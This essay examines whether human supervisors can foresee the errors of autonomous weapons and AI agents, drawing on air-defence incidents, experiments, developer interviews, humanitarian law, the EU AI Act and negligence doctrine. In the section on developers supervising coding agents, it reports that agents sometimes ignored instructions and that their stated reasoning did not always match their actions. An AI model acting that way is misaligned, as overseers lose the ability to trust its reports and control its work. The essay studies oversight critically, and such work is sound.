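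The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew sent a radio signal that should have made a friendly aircraft identify itself, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. British investigators found that the classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the threat known from Iraq, and that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

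This crew needed to know that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles and that the identification equipment often failed, but they didn't need to foresee where a Tornado would appear. Both weaknesses had shown up before the invasion, but the army treated the classification errors as a software problem it would soon fix, rather than warning its crews. A minute might have been long enough for a lieutenant who had good reason to doubt the screen. The incident therefore supports requiring supervisors to predict what kinds of error a system makes, and counts against relying on a veto by people who lack this knowledge.

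Some crews have had even less time. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Tor-M1 missile system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. According to the Iranian commander, the operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried to get authorisation from his superiors but couldn't reach them.

Trusting a system too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew disregarded correct information from the ship's system about whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Supervisors must therefore judge when to trust a system, which is harder than learning to always trust it or always distrust it.

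Bode and Watts conclude that human control of air defences has in some situations become meaningless, because operators have a role that is minimal but impossibly complex. The cases they examine in detail are all failures. These are good evidence of how supervision breaks down, but not of how often it does, because there is no accident to investigate when a crew correctly vetoes an attack.

### Vetoing a choice of target

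Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) tested a veto in an experiment reported in *Capable but Amoral?*. They recruited members of the public online to play drone operators in a simulation, and analysed the choices of 428. Some had to bring down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, knowing that the crash would endanger people below. They chose among three crash sites, with risks such as an 83% chance of killing 34 people or a 51% chance of killing 87. Others had to decide where to deliver gas masks. Every participant made four decisions with an AI system and four with a human expert, and had 30 seconds for each. In one group, the AI or human expert recommended an option, while in the other it chose an option that the participant could veto.

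The percentages of participants who switched to a different option were:

| Decision | From the human expert's option | From the AI system's option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 49% | 55% |
| 3 | 46% | 39% |
| 4 | 43% | 38% |

These operators were not passive, since they overruled the AI system in at least 38% of cases. But neither expert ever gave clearly bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have caught a serious mistake. An operator who overruled the system at random half the time would block half of its errors and half of its good choices.

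Tolmeijer and colleagues found no significant difference between the group that received recommendations and the group with a veto, but this is weak evidence that the two roles are equivalent. Their estimate is compatible with almost no difference or with odds of following the expert more than twice as high in one role as in the other.

Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded 47 of the 475 people who had passed the earlier checks, or about 10%, for failing to decide in time. This bears more directly on intervention than the study's more prominent results, because if a weapon goes ahead unless someone vetoes its choice, an operator who misses the deadline has in effect approved the attack. The 47 were not under combat stress, but they also had much less training than a soldier.

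### Guessing whether a machine will fail

To veto the right choices, a supervisor has to recognise when the machine is likely to fail. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that measured this ability. Some of the paper's writers were among the researchers involved. Participants watched the beginnings of recorded landings in a lunar lander game and predicted whether each spacecraft would land safely or crash, and they could earn more money by being right. They predicted 68% of landings correctly when a human expert was flying and 58% when an AI system was. They also took longer over the AI system's landings and, judging by their own estimates of their scores, didn't realise that they had done worse on them.

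If safe landings and crashes were equally common, guessing would give 50%, so the participants were only slightly better than chance at predicting how the AI system would fare. Suppose the drone's supervisor judges patrols equally well, recognising 58% of those that will go wrong and correctly passing 58% of those that won't. If eight out of 100 patrols would go wrong, she stops about five of them and 39 of the other 92, so only about one in nine of her interventions is justified. Her commander would soon tell her to intervene less, and she would then let more of the bad patrols continue.

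The result is from one game, and a supervisor who had worked with the same system for a year might do better. A 2018 study by Arjun Chandrasekaran and colleagues gives some support for this. Becoming familiar with a program that answered questions about pictures helped people predict its answers and errors, whereas the explanations then available did not. That program was much simpler than today's AI agents, and familiarity becomes less useful whenever the makers change a system.

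The lunar lander experiment shows that a supervisor's confidence is poor evidence that she can predict the system she supervises. If control required supervisors to predict each success or failure, the people in the experiment would have had very little control. One could conclude either that such systems are out of control or that someone other than the supervisor should make the predictions, and the experiment doesn't settle which.

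### How developers supervise software agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked people who supervise AI agents at work how they do it. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They found four forms of oversight, and developers had trouble anticipating the agent or its mistakes in each:

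| Form | What developers did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Set permissions and standing instructions before giving the agent a task | The agent sometimes ignored instructions, and developers prepared only for failures they had met or imagined |
| Co-planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
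| Real-time monitoring | Watched the agent's log or stated reasoning while it worked | Few did this, and the stated reasons didn't always match what the agent did |
| Post hoc review | Read the finished code and ran tests on it | A correction could bring unwanted changes elsewhere, so they had to review the code again |

One developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made a different one in another part. Another developer had to stop an agent, rewrite its instructions and start again because giving it new information halfway through the task hadn't corrected it. Developers often relied on crude signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

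The developers coped because they could usually discard the result. Some ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from doing harm outside it, and many gave agents tasks small enough to check afterwards. This is evidence against requiring supervisors to predict an agent's steps when its work is reversible, and against relying on intervention during a run, which most of the developers hardly attempted.

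The developers still made predictions of another kind. Several assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. Others assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. Some simply trusted the agent when they were working in an unfamiliar programming language or library. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an unmanageable amount of material. If an assumption is wrong, the developer may not find out until the code is in use and someone else has suffered the consequences.

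Interviews can show what developers believe they do, but not how many errors they miss. These developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring easier to skip. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect longer tasks to require more monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite this study in their argument about declining oversight, but the two papers are not independent evidence for it because Samir Passi is an author of both.

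### Better interfaces, more training and more time

Defenders of human supervision can reply that these failures come from bad design and that better design would restore control. Some evidence supports them. In the takeover studies, drivers took over faster when they had an audible or vibrating alert, or had practised beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues propose further remedies, including deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help supervisors catch up after their attention wanders, training in recognising fatigue, and rotating people between duties. They base these proposals on research on attention and automation, but don't test them on supervisors of AI agents.

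The military record is less encouraging. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy ran a seven-year research project and redesigned the ship's displays to remove obvious causes of error. Human-factors analysts still doubted that even the best-trained crew could cope with so much data under stress. After the Patriot incidents, crews received slightly longer training, but it was much the same as before. Showing supervisors simulated errors would be a better remedy for lack of practice. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The drone's supervisor could then see a mistake on every patrol instead of once in four months, but she would learn to recognise only the kinds of mistake her trainers had thought of.

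Slowing a machine down gives people more time to think, but some tasks can't be delayed. After 2003, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from an air force controller to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote that this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. The patrol drone could wait for its supervisor's consent and lose only some targets, but in missile defence failing to fire may also get people killed.

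An army can also give each person less to follow by dividing the work. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the Reaper, an armed drone whose pilot and sensor operator share the work with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. But large numbers of autonomous systems are attractive partly because they need few people. If one supervisor watches 12 patrol drones in turn for five seconds each, every drone flies more than a kilometre between looks. Boardman and McNeish accept that people sometimes can't supervise so many systems, and that control may then be feasible only in advance.

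Christen and colleagues would reverse the roles, so that a person decides first and an AI system objects if it detects a likely mistake. In one of their examples, an AI system chooses a park as the place to bring down a terrorist's drone because few people are there. The supervisor hastily approves without noticing that a kindergarten is holding a garden party in the park. They suggest that if she had to choose the site herself, she might check who was there, and it would be clearer who was responsible for the choice. But she would need time to check, and some of Tolmeijer and colleagues' participants couldn't decide within 30 seconds even with an expert's help. The lunar lander experiment gives the proposal only limited support, because it showed that people find human pilots easier to predict than an AI system, but not that an AI system can predict when a human is about to make a mistake.

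## What the law requires people to foresee

The patrol drone's supervisor may fail to anticipate a mistake, or may anticipate it but have no working radio. The law also requires foresight from the state that buys the drone and the officer who launches it. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined it, but most lawyers regard its basic rules on attacks as customary law that binds every state.

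| Rule in Additional Protocol I | Who must look ahead | When | What they must foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, review of new weapons | The state that develops or acquires the weapon | Before adopting it | Whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |
| Article 51(4), indiscriminate attacks | Those who attack | Before launch | Whether they can aim the weapon at a military target and limit its effects |
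| Article 51(5)(b), proportionality | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before launch | The likely harm to civilians and the military advantage |
| Article 57(2)(a), precautions | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before launch | Whether the target is military, and whether another method would do less harm |
| Article 57(2)(b), cancelling an attack | Those who can still stop it | Until it is too late to stop | Whether the earlier forecast still holds |

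### At launch

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks with weapons "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". In 1944 and 1945 Japan released about 9,000 balloons carrying bombs to drift across the Pacific on the wind. One killed a woman and five children who found it on a picnic in Oregon. The Japanese forces could predict roughly which continent the balloons would reach, but not whether one would land near soldiers or civilians.

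This rule requires a bound on a weapon's effects that separates military targets from civilians. If the patrol drone's square contains a village, the officer needs grounds for expecting that the drone will stay inside the square and attack only armoured vehicles. The protocol sets no maximum error rate, so a drone that mistakes two lorries in a thousand for armoured vehicles may be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful beside a busy road.

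Even if the drone attacks a real armoured vehicle, the strike may kill civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose one armoured vehicle in 20 has four civilians close to it, and a missile would kill half of them. The average number of civilian deaths per strike is then

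0.05 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.1

On market days, when two vehicles in five have civilians close by, the average rises to 0.8 deaths. The officer can see that market day is eight times as dangerous without knowing which vehicle the drone will find. But the protocol contains no formula for comparing 0.8 deaths with the value of destroying a vehicle. An average also may not be the right measure, since a small chance of killing 50 people might matter more to her decision than the average suggests.

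In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. By that test, the officer can't excuse a strike on market day by saying she never asked when the market was. She may have an excuse if the villagers were holding a wedding that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed.

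If the drone mistakes a lorry for an armoured vehicle, the problem is different, because the target itself is civilian. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The officer can't inspect a vehicle the drone hasn't found yet, so she can only check beforehand that the drone's software distinguishes armoured vehicles from lorries well enough in that terrain and light. If a supervisor could feasibly look at each target before the missile is launched, it is hard to argue that the officer's check was everything feasible.

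### When civilians arrive an hour later

Now suppose the valley is empty at launch and a group of civilians arrives an hour later. If the radio link works and the supervisor sees them beside the drone's target, Article 57(2)(b) applies. Those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

If the link is down, the group's arrival doesn't become apparent to anyone who could act on it. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty in Article 57(2)(b) falls only on people with "the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack". On that reading, neither the officer nor the supervisor breaches the duty by failing to recall a drone they can't reach.

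The officer still had duties before launch. She couldn't know whether civilians would wander into the danger area unnoticed on this patrol, but she could foresee a chance of about 22%, as in the earlier example. She could also expect the radio to fail behind the hills. Article 57 requires her to take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack. If the drone can hold its fire whenever the link fails, and would still find most of its targets, she should use that setting. If it can't, she should consider a shorter patrol.

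Her position is different if the civilians are fleeing a battle that began after the launch and that nobody had reason to expect. The law judges her by the information reasonably available when she decided, so she may have broken no rule even though people died. But if the link returns for a minute, she must take the news into account. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and she doesn't meet that requirement if she makes one forecast and then ignores what happens.

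Article 41 also prohibits attacks on people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as having surrendered. An officer who sends a drone against crewed vehicles must expect that some crews may surrender, even if she can't predict when.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knew when launching it that it would cause clearly excessive harm. An officer who should have foreseen the deaths but didn't may therefore not have committed that crime, even if her attack made her state break the law.

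### Before anyone uses the weapon

Article 36 requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers may not know where an officer will use the weapon ten years later. Singapore told the UN expert group in 2026 that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", and that lawyers assess a weapon by its normal, intended or expected use in combat (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript).

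Reviewers of the drone could rely on the kinds of evidence engineers collect, such as error rates in clear air and fog. Those figures protect civilians only if the officer receives them, and a review, like a certificate, becomes less reliable when the drone's software changes.

The United States has an internal rule, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The weapon must also complete its attacks within the period and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or request further human input.

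These forecasts are demanding, particularly the one about enemies who adapt. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The directive doesn't require anyone to supervise each attack, so it could allow the patrol drone to fly without a radio link if its tests and limits were good enough. It is only departmental policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or other countries. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

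### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The ICRC thinks states should add to these rules. Its May 2021 position called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained" (reprinted in ICRC 2022). Because the definition covers use as well as design, the same weapon may be predictable at sea but unpredictable in a city.

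"Sufficiently" leaves the threshold open, and "explained" is harder to justify than "predicted". If a neural network guides a missile that can search only a small stretch of empty sea for one minute, the user can predict the effects well enough to protect civilians, even if no one can explain how the network recognises a ship. An explanation would be more useful over land, where it might reveal that the software mistakes lorries with poles for armoured vehicles.

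The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest. In August 2026, its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed allowing autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This restriction would make the officer's forecast much easier, because a tank is much less likely to become civilian during a patrol than an object that is a military target only because of how it is used. For example, an army may hire a civilian bus to carry soldiers and return it to its owner an hour before the drone arrives.

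This restriction would roughly preserve what armies have usually done. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that armies are loosening their constraints on where they use these weapons and what they target.

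On 18 November 2026, as states met in Geneva to decide their next steps, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that they must "act now" to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days later, after the meeting ended, the ICRC repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

### What the UN experts agreed

The wording on prediction changed several times while the UN's expert group was drafting its report. In January 2026, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Predictability and reliability were back by July. According to the ICRC's working paper, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required both, along with traceability and explainability, and paragraph 32 prohibited the use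 of autonomous weapons where their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law).

In the final session, one delegation said that the group had struggled to use terms with separate technical meanings. A UN transcript records its view that a system has to be predictable and explainable enough "to inform the human judgment". The group adopted its report on 4 September without the words "predictable" or "explainable". The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, includes an account of the agreement by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group. He said the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and "anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances. People would still have to foresee the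 weapons' effects, but not the machine's actions. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

The report also covers the patrol drone more clearly than the Dutch and French definitions do. According to another UN transcript, the chair said on the last day that the group's description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The drone would therefore still fit the description if its radio were working. He also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The description applies to the drone because it chooses from a class of targets, armoured vehicles.

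During the last week, states disagreed most sharply about when people must make their forecast. The chair had proposed that humans could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects" that an attack would be lawful. Several states responded to this wording or to an Irish alternative, under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgment throughout the operation:

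| State | Position | What it would mean for the patrol drone |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Humans need not make a determination for each use, since measures taken beforehand may be enough and the lawful result is what matters | Limits built into the drone or set in advance could suffice |
| Singapore | Retain the word "anticipated", and don't demand a capacity to intervene throughout, because air defences have only seconds | The officer must look ahead but may not need to intervene |
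| Canada | Refer to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate | The officer answers for the market but perhaps not for a secret wedding |
| Norway | A judgment before activation is sometimes enough, but people must be able to reassess when circumstances change | Losing the radio link for an hour could be a legal problem |
| Pakistan | A forecast made in good faith must not replace the ability to constrain the weapon | The officer's diligence is not enough if she can't make the drone comply |

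Norway's position, which fits Article 57 best, is that if the law requires someone to make a judgment at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway explained that it wasn't asking for constant human control. For air defence at sea, the crew may be able to make all the necessary judgments before switching the weapon on, but operators usually can't make them all in advance for a two-hour patrol over a populated valley.

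Pakistan's distinction between care and capacity shows a weakness in the chair's wording. An officer may carefully study the valley, consult her lawyers and sincerely conclude that the attack will be lawful, but she lacks the capacity to give effect to that judgment if the drone she sends ignores half of her limits.

The ICRC told the group that existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. To control those effects, people must be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" them. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria also wanted the text to mention a limit on the number of attacks. Norway suggested that the weapon should need fresh authorisation after a certain number. Such a limit would partly address Roff and Moyes's worry that armies will treat a whole campaign as one attack, because someone would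 have to make a new forecast after, say, the first missile.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the review conference, held from 16 to 20 November, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a new protocol.

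### Foreseeing the unexpected in civilian systems

The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but it regulates the supervision of civilian systems in more detail than any treaty does for weapons. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls by urgency. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", disregard its output, and stop it safely.

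Someone can recognise unexpected performance only if she expects something else. Suppose the software normally marks 10% of calls as urgent. In a day with 500 calls, the supervisor should expect about 50 urgent ones, with a standard deviation of

√(500 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 6.7

if the calls are independent. If only 20 calls come up as urgent, the total is more than four standard deviations too low, and she should investigate. She needs only a statistical prediction for this. But it doesn't tell her which urgent calls the software missed, and someone may die while she waits for the day's total. The participants in the lunar lander experiment, who were only slightly better than chance at predicting an AI system's success, are a warning against expecting her to spot individual errors unaided.

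The act requires more foresight from the provider. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This means use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider does not have to foresee every misuse, but if the software works only in French, the provider should foresee that a hurried dispatcher will try it on a call in English.

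The act applies a similar test to changes to a system. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the act. A change in the system's intended purpose also counts. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment aren't substantial. The provider can therefore let the software learn new street names without a new assessment, but probably can't let it start ranking police calls.

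These duties aren't yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, including the ranking of emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

American law on medical devices specifies in more detail how a company should plan such changes. In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In guidance for devices that use AI, the FDA asks the company to describe the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

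For example, a company might make software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. An approved plan could let the company retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If it finds 372 out of 400, its success rate is 93%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it passes. The FDA has approved a limit on how the software may change and a test of whether it has stayed within that limit, without anyone predicting what the new version will do with a particular patient's scan. The test must cover different groups of patients, because a good average could hide a worse result for one group, as with the drone that learned to mistake milk tankers for targets.

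### Negligence

If a civilian system hurts someone, a court may have to decide what its maker or user should have foreseen. In the Scottish case *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin described a duty to avoid acts that "you can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure your neighbour". Later judges worked out how precise this foresight has to be.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was severely burned in an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns of some kind were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a company whose delivery robot runs someone over can be liable if it should have foreseen a collision, even if it did not predict the person or the route.

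Foreseeable harm isn't always enough. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. Players had done this only about six times in roughly 30 years, and the Lords decided that the club could reasonably ignore so small a risk. An American judge, Learned Hand, put a similar idea into a formula in 1947. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

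where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If a delivery robot has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing an injury worth $1 million, its owner should pay up to $200 a year for a sensor that would prevent it. Like Wallach's idea of risk, the formula requires an estimate of probability but no point prediction.

Courts also judge people by what they could have known at the time. *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients who were paralysed in 1947 after their anaesthetic was contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The hospital wasn't negligent, because nobody knew of the danger then. A hospital that made the same mistake after doctors had published the explanation would not have had that excuse. Similarly, a company that has learned of a new kind of error in its AI systems can't use that excuse if the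 error happens again.

Some laws compensate victims even if the company was careful. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning. Manufacturers can generally still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to predict their products' behaviour.

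### Whether weapons need a new rule

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and sees no convincing case for further restrictions. Türkiye joined the consensus on the September report on the understanding that the report's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. The United States has argued more narrowly that humanitarian law doesn't itself require human control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain accepted this in 2025 but replied that human control is essential for complying with the law.

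People who want a new treaty don't necessarily disagree about what the law already requires. The July draft would ban weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and the ICRC says this reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. If the ICRC is right, an officer already breaks the law by launching a drone whose effects she can't foresee well enough to protect civilians. Wood thinks limits set in advance can secure control, but still accepts that using a weapon that is too unpredictable may be unlawful.

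The case for a new ban therefore rests mainly on enforcement and detail. Judges have turned "reasonably foreseeable" into a usable standard by deciding many ordinary accident claims, but few military attacks come before a court. Each state reviews its own weapons and needn't publish the results, so two states could buy the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and neither would have to explain why. States that haven't joined Additional Protocol I can also dispute which of its duties bind them. A treaty could settle some of these disagreements beforehand.

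Israel objects that the law should focus on results rather than on how people reach decisions. This works for a weapon engineers can test in conditions close to those of its use, but it is less convincing for the patrol drone, because no one knows the result in this valley until the missile has landed. Until then, the quality of the officer's forecast and her ability to act on new information are among the few things anyone can check.

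But a ban on "unpredictable" weapons wouldn't settle much if each state could decide for itself what the word meant. The ICRC acknowledged at the September talks that even the measures it wanted to make compulsory set no maximum area or time. Specific rules, such as permitting attacks only on objects that are military by nature, would do more because they reduce what the officer has to foresee. The military drawback is that an army couldn't send an autonomous weapon against a bridge or a farmhouse that enemy soldiers were using, even where it could show that no civilians were near.
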